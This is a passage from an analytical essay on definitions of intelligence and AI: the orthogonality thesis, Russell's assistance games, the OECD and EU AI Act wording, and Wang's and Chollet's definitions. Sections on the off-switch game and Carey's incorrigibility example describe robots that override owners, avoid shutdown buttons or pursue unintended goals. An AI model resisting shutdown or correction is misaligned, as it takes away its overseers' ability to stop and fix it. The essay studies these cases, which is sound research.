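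Muehlhauser admitted that the definition was imprecise, and compared it to "self-driving car". People have used that term vaguely since the 1930s, without settling whether a car that follows a buried cable counts, and this doesn't seem to have held engineers back much. The comparison is fair, but it also shows that engineers without an exact definition need exact measures of narrower things. For self-driving cars, they had measures such as accident rates and the share of a journey that a car could drive by itself.

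Dividing by resources has the drawback, discussed earlier, of favouring efficient but weak systems. It suits Bostrom's question particularly badly, because an inefficient machine with a warehouse full of computers could do far more harm than an efficient one in a phone. Yudkowsky accepted that anyone interested in raw impact should leave out the division.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, went further and gave up the word "intelligence". They noted that people associate it with being careful and reliable, and in China also with modesty. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall had suggested that machines may turn out more moral than people, partly because criminals tend to have lower IQs. Muehlhauser and Helm replied that whatever explains this in humans needn't apply to machines. They therefore wrote "machine superoptimizer" for a machine that is extremely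 good at achieving its goals, whatever those are. The term doesn't lead readers to expect that the machine will be honest, decide that it has made enough paperclips, or listen to moral arguments. Being extremely good at achieving goals is a poor account of what people mean by "intelligence" by Carnap's first criterion, but Muehlhauser and Helm were no longer offering it as one.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

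The change of word matters because the best-known objection to Bostrom's argument is that it uses "intelligence" in two senses. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the case for worrying about AI from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity.

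They think both premises are true when suitably understood. But the premise about control concerns *general* intelligence, since Bostrom's book defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. The orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at pursuing a goal the system already has. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

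Müller and Cannon consider whether one meaning of intelligence could work for both, and first try general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds, and change them. A machine that exceeded people in every domain should be able to do this too, so Müller and Cannon see no reason to think that it could have just any goal. Then they try instrumental intelligence. Programs already play Go better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they consider only the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to step outside the game and realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that a program could think of these things but couldn't also think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

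They illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while a general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, and thinks it sometimes would, but he expects it to change the goal only rarely. Suppose a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips considers whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. It would have to judge "better" by the standard it already has, the number of paperclips, and by that standard keeping its goal will nearly always be the better choice.

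He describes one exception, in which a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maker and orders it to adopt conservation as its goal. The captor will destroy every paperclip it can find if the paperclip maker refuses, and will make and preserve a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it obeys. The paperclip maker gives up its goal because doing so produces more paperclips.

Häggström also distinguishes two senses in which a thought could be "accessible" to a machine. The machine may be able to consider the thought, or it may be able to conclude that the thought is true. A very intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence makes it less likely to conclude that this is true. One of Müller and Cannon's examples was the thought that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström says that for a machine that cares only about Go, "negative utility"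 means winning fewer games, so the thought is false. This reading is convenient for his argument, but Müller and Cannon were plainly talking about ethics. His other answer is better. The machine could agree that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments and do it anyway, because it doesn't care about the Ten Commandments.

Bostrom argues that the machine would stop only if three disputed claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent who knows them will act on them. He doubts that all three are true but can't rule it out.

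Häggström has the stronger argument on the main point. Müller and Cannon are right that a machine capable of escaping human control would have to understand a great deal, including ethics. It could hardly exploit people's promises without knowing what a promise is. But it could understand a moral reason without being moved by it, just as a tobacco company's lawyer may know the case against smoking better than the campaigners do. The example of the general also works against Müller and Cannon, because she changes her mind about a battle while keeping her goal of winning the war. Replacing "superintelligence" with "superoptimizer" in both premises removes the ambiguity. The remaining question is whether being extremely good at achieving goals in many environments would be enough to escape control, and it is hard to see why a lack of moral motivation would prevent that.

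Müller and Cannon considered the possibility of moral insight without moral motivation, and said that anyone who relied on it would have to argue for it. That demand is reasonable if the conclusion is that disaster is likely, but less reasonable if the conclusion is only that there is a risk, since the mere possibility of a machine with moral insight but no moral motivation gives that conclusion some support. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for using the thesis that hostile AI is possible as though it showed that hostile AI is probable. The criticism is sound wherever people do this. Häggström puts the risk over the next century at roughly 10%, but he bases that figure on other arguments. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage, perhaps even cause a catastrophe, but they don't think that superintelligence would be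 the cause.

### Could a machine revise its final goal?

Häggström's reply depends on a standard argument that a rational agent won't change its final goal, because it would judge any change by the goal it has now. A final goal has no higher goal above it that could justify the change.

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig criticised this argument in *Fully Autonomous AI*, published in *Science and Engineering Ethics* in 2020. His first objection is that what a goal means depends on how the agent understands the world. For example, a machine built to make paperclips might decide that nothing counts as a paperclip if there is no paper left and nobody to clip it. It would then stop well before it had turned all the paper and people into paperclips. Defining the goal in technical terms doesn't entirely solve the problem, because technical terms depend on scientific theories, which may turn out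 to be wrong. A chemist today couldn't follow an old instruction to collect phlogiston, the substance that people once thought burning things gave off.

This is a good argument, and Bostrom had noted in passing that an agent may have to restate its goal when its picture of the world changes. A machine that reconsiders what counts as a paperclip hasn't rejected its goal of making paperclips. But what it does may surprise its designers just as much as if it had, and Totschnig thinks that for practical purposes the machine would be deciding its goal for itself.

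He also argues that a general AI would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, and would drop any goal it found to lack that support. He concludes that the fear of a paperclip machine and the hope of keeping a superhuman AI under our control are both unfounded.

This part is less convincing, because it assumes that the machine would care whether its goals were justified. Many football fans know they have no good reason to prefer their team to a local rival, but they keep supporting it. If a machine did care about justification, having justified goals would be one of its goals, and Bostrom explicitly allowed for agents with final goals about their own goals. Totschnig makes it plausible that a general intelligence *could* be like this, but he doesn't show that every general intelligence would be.

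The standard argument covers only changes that an agent considers and chooses, so it doesn't rule out that further training or a fault could alter the goal. It also assumes that the agent has a single, settled final goal to judge by. A biologist once asked Häggström why a superintelligent machine couldn't recognise that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. He replied that a machine which changed its mind in this way would never really have had paperclips as its final goal. That reply makes final goals stable by definition, so the argument no longer predicts what any machine will do. Häggström later acknowledged that his reply was somewhat circular.

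### Is the orthogonality thesis a discovery?

If intelligence is skill at finding means, it follows by definition that calling something intelligent doesn't imply a particular goal. Bostrom's thesis also claims that the various combinations of intelligence and goals could exist, which the definition doesn't establish. Height and weight are separate ideas too, but some combinations of them don't occur, such as an adult who is two metres tall and weighs ten kilos.

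Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's who later worked on CoinRun, tried to supply the missing argument in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He begins by conceding that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that concern the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complicated to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to look up. With these exceptions, he thinks the thesis is trivially true of machines whose designers write the goal as a separate utility function, because they can swap that function for another and the rest of the machine will work as before. AIXI has this design, since it pursues whatever it receives rewards for.

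Neural networks and people have no such separate part, so Armstrong needs other arguments for them. One is that human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and engineers who could build a human-level AI could presumably give it any goal that some human has had. He also says that a critic would have to believe there is some goal that no efficient system could pursue, even if a whole society spent a million years trying to build one.

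That would be a surprising fact, so the restricted thesis is probably true. It is therefore more than a consequence of the definition, though "discovery" is a little too strong a word for it because it rests on thought experiments. Armstrong says that his arguments don't prove the thesis for machines that people could actually build, and only make it more likely. He thinks it is mainly useful to designers as a warning that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals. Some researchers needed that warning, since he cites several who had argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would behave morally or tend towards a particular morality.

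The thesis is much less informative about which goals a machine will have. Designers use particular training methods and data, which may make some combinations of intelligence and goals common and others very rare, just as diet and anatomy do with combinations of height and weight. Researchers need experiments on trained systems to find out which are common, and they can't begin those experiments without some way of telling what a system's goal is.

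## Two definitions revised over the source of goals, Russell's and the OECD's

Bostrom kept goals out of his definition of intelligence so that he could ask which goals would be dangerous. Stuart Russell shared Bostrom's worry about powerful machines with the wrong goals, but concluded that researchers should change the definition of AI. In 2023 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, revised its definition of an AI system because some systems have objectives that people didn't directly define.

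### Russell's case against the standard model

Russell helped write the definition he later criticised. The first edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig, published in 1995, described the right action as the one that will make the agent most successful. It added that this leaves the problem of deciding how and when to evaluate success. The textbook's rational agent is evaluated by a performance measure, but somebody has to choose that measure. Russell and Norvig knew that the choice could go wrong, because their 2010 edition includes the example of the vacuum cleaner that tips out its dust to sweep it up again.

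In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell made the source of a machine's objectives the central problem. He wrote that people are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives, and that AI researchers had applied the same definition to machines. But machines have no objectives of their own, so people build a machine that optimises, give it an objective and let it run. Russell called this approach the standard model. He argued that if the objective is wrong and the machine is more capable than we are, it will achieve the objective at our expense.

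Russell's example is a social media algorithm that tries to maximise clicks. It can show people what they already like, but it can also change them so that their clicks become easier to predict, perhaps by making their politics more extreme. Russell blames such algorithms for the resurgence of fascism, among other things. A plausible mechanism is weak support for such a large claim, but it does show how a simple program could do harm by achieving its goal.

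The textbook's fourth edition (2020) makes a more limited criticism. The standard model suits chess and finding the shortest route because they come with an objective built in, but driving doesn't come with one. A driverless car has to weigh arriving sooner against braking gently and giving cyclists more room, and nobody can write down the right balance for every street.

Russell proposed instead that machines are "beneficial to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives". *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, a 2025 paper, lists three principles behind this idea. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

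In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) proposed "a more sensible definition of AI" as machines that pursue our objectives. He still considered the old definition of intelligence perfectly reasonable for humans, so his revision changes what AI researchers should try to build more than what "intelligent" means. A machine that turned everything into paperclips would still be good at achieving its objective, but it would fail by the new standard.

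This definition poorly matches how people ordinarily use the term, since they call a program AI even if a fraudster uses it to imitate voices. It makes more sense as a working definition.

### An assistance game

Before he wrote the book, Russell had worked out a mathematical version of the idea with three colleagues. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and revises these probabilities as it watches her. It doesn't adopt her desires as its own, so if she wants coffee every morning, it should learn to make her coffee rather than to want coffee itself.

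In their example, the person needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ (theta) to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose the robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely, and knows that she will make two staples if θ is below one third. When she makes two staples, the robot concludes that θ is between 0 and one third, with an average of one sixth. It therefore makes 90 staples, which it expects to be worth 90 × 5/6 = 75 to her, rather than 50 of each, which would be worth 50.

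A person who knows that the robot is learning from her has a reason to teach it. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly better. The robot expects her to make whatever is worth most to her at that moment. If she makes two staples, it will infer that she prefers staples, probably by a lot, and if she makes one of each, it will infer that she values them equally.

| The person makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
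|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She gives up 0.02 by making one of each and gains 4.1. The same reasoning applies whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to teach, even when this gets them less immediately, and shouldn't assume that everything users do is the best way of getting what they want.

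They also tested this in a simulation where a robot learned to navigate a grid by watching a demonstration. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots did better after demonstrations meant to teach than after demonstrations that collected the most reward. The demonstrators were simulated too, so the experiment doesn't show that real people teach this well.

Legg and Hutter's agent also has to discover its goal, but it does so from a reward that arrives after it acts. In an assistance game, the robot can learn from what another agent does, such as giving a demonstration or answering a question. The two parties adjust to each other, which restores some of what Weinbaum and Veitas thought goal-based definitions leave out. The goal is now in the person instead of the machine, but it is still given, because θ is fixed before the game begins and never changes.

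### Why an uncertain machine defers

Russell's main claim for the new definition is that a machine unsure of our objectives will ask permission and let us switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) derived this from a model in which a robot can carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for a person to let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

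Suppose a household robot is considering selling its owner's old piano. It estimates a 60% chance that she would be glad, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 40% chance that she would be sorry, which would be worth −10. If it sells the piano without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it asks and she always decides correctly, the piano is sold only if she would be glad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot should ask, and it has no reason to disable its off switch.

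Her decision is useful to the robot because it gives information about what she wants. A power cut would also stop the sale, but power cuts aren't more likely when a plan is bad. Uncertainty alone wouldn't make the robot defer to her. Russell noted in his 2022 essay that if the machine can't learn anything more about the true objective, it may as well act on the average of the possibilities. A robot that couldn't reach the owner would therefore sell the piano, because the average, 2, is more than 0.

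The argument becomes weaker if the owner makes mistakes or the robot is more confident. The table uses the same values of 10 and −10, and compares an owner who never makes the wrong decision with one who makes it 10% of the time.

| Robot's confidence that she would be glad | Sell without asking | Ask an owner who is always right | Ask an owner who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
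| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With these equal stakes, asking is better only if the owner is less likely than the robot to be wrong. A robot that is 95% confident should ignore an owner who is wrong 10% of the time.

Sometimes we want that. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't give the child an off switch. But it means Russell's claim in the book that such machines "will necessarily defer to humans" is too strong. Unless the owner never makes mistakes, the robot loses its reason to defer to her as it learns what she wants. This is harmless if the robot has learned correctly.

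### What if the machine's model is wrong?

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a robot that has learned incorrectly because of a programming error. ("CIRL" is the original name for assistance games.) The robot can choose option A, which is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, or option B, which is always worth 1. The variable θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so A is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus.

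The faulty robot calculates that A is worth either 2 or 54. In both cases it ranks A above B and above shutting down, which is worth 0. It uses the person's orders only as evidence about θ, and no value of θ would change its choice. It doesn't consider that the sign might be wrong. In 5% of all cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the person loses 50. This reduces the average result by 2.5, which is more than the robot can make up in the other cases.

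Carey then supposed that engineers program the robot to obey every shutdown order without calculating whether it should. The person can tell it to choose B and shut it down if it starts on A instead. The person now gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. But the loss returns if the robot can avoid the place where the shutdown button works.

This undermines the idea that uncertainty can replace a reliable off switch, though it doesn't make the standard model any better, since a machine with a fixed objective and the same error would also choose A. People need a switch mostly when something has gone wrong that the designers didn't foresee, and a robot can be uncertain only about possibilities that its model includes. Under Russell's revision, designers don't have to specify our objectives completely, but they still have to specify which objectives are possible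 and how behaviour reveals them. Another difficulty is that a system trained to help people might learn some other goal, as the CoinRun agent did.

### Progress on assistance games

For years, researchers studied assistance games only in simple settings. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes the first method for solving them on a large scale, in a version of the video game Minecraft with over 10^400 possible goals. The assistant helps a player build a house without being told what it should look like. When it builds the walls too tall and the player breaks an extra block, it works out the right height and removes the others. It also helped real players build houses that were not in its training data.

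Assistance games are generally too hard to solve exactly, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identified a class of them in which the robot can learn the goal in a single step. The person shows what she wants by choosing between actions that would serve the task equally well. For example, someone who could start a model with either of two blocks might pick the one that belongs to only one of the possible designs. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) covers repeated games and gives efficient methods for the human and the assistant to each learn a nearly optimal strategy.

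This is better evidence of fruitfulness than Goertzel could offer for his formulas. The new definition can't account for all of it, because the first assistance games came three years before the book. *AssistanceZero* also presents assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model using people's judgements of its answers. No one has yet shown that assistance games can produce a general assistant, and it is much easier to tell when a Minecraft house is finished than when most tasks people want help with are.

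### Do people have objectives to find?

Assistance games assume that the person has a reward function. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which function she has is different from being unsure whether she has one. It appeals to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure. If he was right, a woman choosing between a demanding career and more time with her children may have no exact rate at which she would trade one for the other, and so no rate for a machine to discover. The paper adds that even a correct description of what people choose doesn't establish what a machine ought to do.

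The first objection is serious but not fatal. A robot can help someone pack a suitcase without a complete theory of her values, and it could ask her about hard choices instead of inferring an exchange rate. But her answer might partly settle what she wants rather than just reveal an exchange rate that already exists, and the standard assistance game doesn't allow for that.

Russell acknowledges that people act against their own preferences, so a machine that assumed perfect rationality would conclude that the loser of a chess game wanted to lose. He also acknowledges that different people want incompatible things. The most important problem for the definition is that preferences change. Russell asks whether a machine in 2022 should serve a person as she is then or as she will be in 2035, and warns that the machine might gradually change her preferences to easier ones to satisfy. He suggests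 that children acquire many of their preferences by working out what would explain the behaviour of people around them.

That suggestion addresses the question Weinbaum and Veitas asked about how goals arise, but it isn't part of the definition. Russell's revision answers a practical version of their objection, because it no longer assumes that designers can write the right goal into a machine. But it doesn't explain where human goals come from, and the machine still has one given goal, to satisfy human preferences.

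### The OECD removes "human-defined"

In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". In November 2023 its member countries approved a version that removed "human-defined" and referred instead to "explicit or implicit objectives". They also added that the system infers from its input how to generate outputs, and included "content" among the outputs to make clear that the definition covers systems that produce text and images.

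The OECD explained the changes in a post on its AI policy website. An objective is explicit if a developer programs it directly into the system. An objective can also be implicit in rules that people write, or the system may be able to learn new objectives. For example, a driverless car that follows traffic rules has the implicit objective of protecting lives but doesn't "know" this. ChatGPT acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

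In an explanatory memorandum, the OECD (2024) distinguishes objectives implicit in rules from those implicit in training data. It also includes objectives that aren't fully known in advance, such as those of a recommender system that gradually learns what a user likes. Such a system resembles Russell's uncertain machine.

The word "implicit" covers both intended and unintended objectives. The people who wrote the traffic rules wanted to protect lives, so the car's implicit objective is still human-defined in a reasonable sense. A language model, however, may have picked up an objective that nobody intended.

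That breadth is useful in a legal definition. The revision prevents a company from arguing, as it could have under the 2019 wording, that its language model is not an AI system because nobody defined the model's objectives.

### The wording in European law

The European Union was preparing its AI Act when the OECD made the change. Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the EU was expected to adopt the new definition to set the law's scope. The definition in Article 3(1) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, closely follows the OECD's. It covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infer from their input how to generate outputs.

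The European Commission interpreted the article in guidelines in February 2025. It described implicit objectives as goals that nobody states but that we can deduce from a system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. These goals may come from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. The Commission also distinguished a system's objectives from its intended purpose, which is the use the provider supplies it for. For example, a company's virtual assistant might have the objective of answering questions accurately from a set of documents, and the intended purpose of helping one department with its work.

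Deducing a goal from behaviour is close to what Orseau and colleagues did with their triangle, and they found that the goal deduced depends on which goals the observer considers. The Commission doesn't need to solve that problem, because any objective counts, explicit or implicit. A court can therefore decide that a system has an objective without establishing exactly what it is.

This also means that the phrase excludes very little, since even a thermostat has an objective in Sutton's sense. The definition excludes systems mainly by requiring that they *infer* how to generate their outputs. The Commission's guidelines give a traditional chess program, which searches through moves and evaluates positions by fixed rules, as an example of a system outside the definition. Such a program has a clear goal and may achieve it better than any human. By McCarthy's definition it has some intelligence,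 but the Commission excludes it because of how it works.

Russell's definition would be a bad one for this law. If "AI" meant only machines that pursue our objectives, a harmful system could escape regulation because its objectives were not ours. The OECD's definition would not help a researcher choose what to build, since it applies both to a good cleaning robot and to one that has learned to scatter dust. The OECD acknowledges that objectives can come from training, which the older definition left out, but does not explain how training produces one objective instead of another. A regulator can apply the Act to a language model without that explanation, but needs it to judge whether retraining the model will remove an unwanted objective.

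## Wang's and Chollet's definitions by learning

The European Commission doesn't count a traditional chess program as AI, however well it plays, because the program only follows fixed rules. For much the same reason, Pei Wang would deny that the program is intelligent. He defines intelligence as the capacity of a system to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". In 2019, François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests for machines, defined it as efficiency in acquiring skills. Both definitions depend on how a system acquires its abilities, whereas goal-based definitions depend on what it achieves.

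### Too little knowledge and too little time

Wang calls a system's knowledge insufficient for a problem if the system doesn't know a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and its resources insufficient if it lacks the time or memory to carry out such a procedure. A sorting program normally has sufficient knowledge and resources, but a night receptionist at a hotel seldom has either.

Wang says an intelligent system must be finite, work in real time and be open. The receptionist is finite because she can remember and attend to only so much, so she has to choose what to neglect. She works in real time because one guest may call while she is checking in another, and directions to the station are useless after the last train has left. She is open because guests can ask her for anything they can put into words and tell her things that contradict her beliefs.

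"Insufficient" is stricter than "limited" because it requires openness. Herbert Simon had argued that people choose reasonably within the limits of what they know and can work out, which he called bounded rationality. Wang points out that a system could cope with such limits by accepting only the tasks it can already do, as a ticket machine does. An open system, like the receptionist, also has to deal with requests it isn't prepared for, such as the awkward guest's.

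Wang defines adaptation as using past experience to predict the future and allocate limited resources. Adaptation must happen within a single system's lifetime, so he excludes evolution, as Minsky and Yudkowsky did.

For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, which people call instinct in animals and computation in computers. He doesn't claim that intelligence always works better. A fixed routine is simpler and more efficient where conditions hardly change, as in operating a lift, and neither works where conditions change chaotically.

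By Wang's definition, a program that plays perfect draughts by fixed rules has no intelligence, while a clumsy robot that slowly learns to avoid the furniture has some. This fits the common feeling that rigid methods aren't intelligent. The definition works less well for a retired engineer who has stopped learning new techniques but can still mend anything, although Wang could reply that she is still adapting because every repair is a little different.

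### The case against counting solved problems

Wang calls definitions by problem-solving ability "Capability-AI" and asks which problems require intelligence. If all problems do, every useful program is AI and the term means no more than "computer application". If only problems that computers can't yet solve require intelligence, a problem stops requiring it as soon as somebody writes a program that solves it. AI is then "whatever hasn't been done yet", a phrase Wang quotes. Researchers have also proposed lists of challenges, such as robotics, game playing or the jobs people do for pay. Wang accepts that these have practical value but sees no explanation of why the listed problems need intelligence and others don't.

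The argument works against a definition that only lists problems to solve. A definition can avoid it by treating intelligence as a matter of degree and requiring success at many different problems, so that a sorting program gets a very low score. Legg and Hutter's definition does this, and Wang doesn't class it as Capability-AI. He groups it with his own as a definition by a general principle, so he needs separate arguments against it.

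One of Wang's complaints is that in their framework an agent's actions can change its rewards but not its environment. This is an overstatement. The rule that governs an environment can specify what happens after the agent knocks down a wall, so the agent can change its surroundings as much as anyone can. It can't change the rule itself, just as people can't change the laws of physics. Wang's other complaint is that the definition ignores the limits on computation that every real test of intelligence imposes.

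Wang also argues that if intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, superintelligence is inevitable, because machines' set keeps growing and ours doesn't. He thinks that if intelligence is a set of principles, we will still be able to understand a machine built on principles we know, even if it solves more problems than we can. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because understanding the principles behind a system doesn't always let us predict what it will produce. Biologists understand natural selection well, for example, but could not have used it to predict that the platypus would evolve.

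### How NARS forms beliefs and goals

Wang designed the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) around his definition. It has built-in rules of inference but hardly any built-in skills. It acquires most of its beliefs, goals and skills from experience, and it can revise all of them.

Since no belief is certain, NARS records how much evidence supports each one. It uses two numbers. If w is the amount of evidence and w⁺ is the part in favour, they are usually

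frequency = w⁺ ÷ w

confidence = w ÷ (w + 1)

If the morning bus was late on 3 days out of 4, the belief that it will be late has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. If it was late on 75 days out of 100, the frequency is still 0.75 but the confidence is 0.99, so one more punctual bus should change the belief much less.

NARS can't follow every line of thought to its end, so it divides its time among its tasks by priorities that depend on its experience. It may handle the same question differently next week, because other beliefs will have higher priority by then. Wang says that attention and forgetting arise from this arrangement, so no one has to program them separately.

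NARS reasons about actions as well as facts. Suppose the owner of a household version gives it the goal of a warm kitchen, and it believes the kitchen is warm when the window is shut. It can derive the goal of shutting the window, and from that the goal of moving the plant on the windowsill. These new goals compete with its other goals for processing time.

A derived goal may not serve the original one if the beliefs behind it are wrong. If the draught really comes from under the door, shutting the window won't help, and a system that is always short of time may never go back to check. It could still be moving the plant in June, pursuing a goal that nobody gave it and that no longer serves any other. Langosco and colleagues' agent similarly went on collecting keys that were useless to it. Wang's definition doesn't mention goals, but his system provides part of what Weinbaum and Veitas wanted,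 because it explains how particular goals can grow out of more general ones, although the first goals still come from outside.

NARS is also better evidence that Wang's definition is fruitful than OpenCog was for Goertzel's formulas, because Wang's conditions determined much of the design. For example, a finite system needs a way to forget, and an open one can't treat any belief as final. It is harder to tell whether the design is good. Wang says that NARS doesn't compete with programs written for particular problems, and that nobody should choose it for a job that an efficient program already does. Ordinary performance comparisons therefore can't answer this question, and Wang offers no other measure that could.

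### The debate of 2020

Wang's paper prompted a special issue of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, *Special Issue “On Defining Artificial Intelligence”* (Monett, Lewis and colleagues, 2020). Its 100 pages contain commentaries and Wang's response. Sutton and Chollet were among the contributors, and Shane Legg reviewed the paper.

Legg was reviewing a rival to the definition he wrote with Hutter, which measures success regardless of the resources used. Wang's definition instead requires a system to adapt with limited resources, whether or not it succeeds. A machine with unlimited time and memory that solved every problem would be as intelligent as possible by Legg and Hutter's definition but not intelligent at all by Wang's, because it would have no need to adapt. Wang had said that Legg and Hutter's definition wasn't wrong but addressed a different problem, and he admired its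 exactness and simplicity.

Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, thought Wang's definition captured many important parts of intelligence but suggested that success at tasks "could play a slightly larger role". This would bring the definition closer to the way people talk about animals and human experts. We call a crow clever when it gets food out of a tube, and we would hesitate to call it clever if it kept adjusting its method but never got any.

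Wang leaves success out of his definition because sensible adjustments can fail when the future differs from the past. This is a good reason not to judge a system by one unlucky result, but a weaker reason to ignore results altogether. A system that adapts sensibly should do better on average in a fairly stable world, which is the only kind of world where Wang thinks intelligence is useful. Albus's probability of success would also have allowed for bad luck. Crosby and Shevlin's "slightly" therefore seems about right.

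In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020), Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, accepted Wang's definition as "a" definition but not as "the" definition. Wang had said that a working definition determines which features of human intelligence a researcher should reproduce and which to ignore. Stone replied that the field then needs many working definitions, so that somebody studies each feature. He also denied that research goes astray merely because it isn't tied to a definition.

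Wang could accept most of this, since he doesn't think any working definition is the correct one. But he thinks that mixing several within a single project causes trouble. The two positions are compatible, because researchers at the same university can use different definitions as long as each project uses only one.

Stone's criticism of the wording is more damaging. He pointed out that "adapt to its environment" implies nothing in particular about beliefs, actions or problems, and that readers need two and a half pages of explanation to understand the definition. He considered this a failure of exactness, a criterion Wang had adopted. Legg and Hutter's formula needs explanation too, so that isn't a fault in itself, but Wang's definition remains inexact after it is explained. He says that one system can be more intelligent than another by acquiring knowledge in more forms, reorganising it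 in more complicated ways or adapting more efficiently. If one system adapts faster and another can use more forms of knowledge, the definition doesn't determine which is more intelligent.

William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, raised a different objection in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2020). He argued that Wang had defined only "intelligence", not AI, and had offered a theory of intelligence. This objection recalls Newell and Simon's reason for defining intelligence by its results. To find out whether adaptation under scarcity explains intelligent behaviour, we need to recognise intelligent behaviour without first checking for adaptation.

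Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University, one of the issue's editors, wrote the warmest commentary. In *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (2020), he called Wang's definition the most important one to date. He compared a working definition to a searchlight, which should be pointed at the central parts of a subject. If psychologists defined a child's cognitive development as the difference between her abilities at two ages, they would collect test scores and neglect the process that produced the change. AI researchers who define intelligence by results could similarly neglect the process that produces those results.

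Thórisson thought that Wang's definition left out an intelligent system's ability to take on constraints from others and to invent its own. Sand adapts to the shape of a bucket, and species adapt by evolution, but nobody can give evolution a constrained task, such as washing the dishes without breaking them or finishing by noon. A teacher can set her own constraint by deciding to mark essays before lunch so that she can write in the afternoon. Thórisson therefore added the words "discretionarily constrained" to the definition. He considered the ability to define, compare and change goals a hallmark of general intelligence, but he allowed the constraints to come from the agent or from someone else, so a system with only given goals could still qualify.

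In a survey that Wang cites, Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis, who also edited the special issue, identified hundreds of definitions of intelligence. Wide agreement with Wang's definition would be some evidence that it meets Carnap's criterion of similarity to ordinary use. Such agreement wouldn't be evidence of fruitfulness, because a researcher can approve of a definition without using it, and can approve of McCarthy's as well. Wang regards surveys as a way of finding dictionary definitions, but he was proposing a working definition.

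### Chollet's efficiency

Chollet's definition restores success to its place but makes allowance for what the success cost. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a high level of skill tells us little about intelligence, because developers can buy skill. They can build in knowledge of the task, or train the system on an enormous number of examples. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Leaving out several details, his formula for a single task is

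intelligence = (skill × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalising is harder when the task differs more from what the system has practised. Chollet averages the result over a range of tasks. He measures knowledge and experience by how much relevant information they contain, so a hundred identical lessons count for little more than one.

Suppose three systems learn a board game until each wins 80% of its games against the same opponent, and the difficulty of generalising is 0.5 for all of them. The units of knowledge and experience are invented.

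| System | Prior knowledge | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90 | 0.4 ÷ 100 = 0.004 |
| B | 10 | 990 | 0.4 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0004 |
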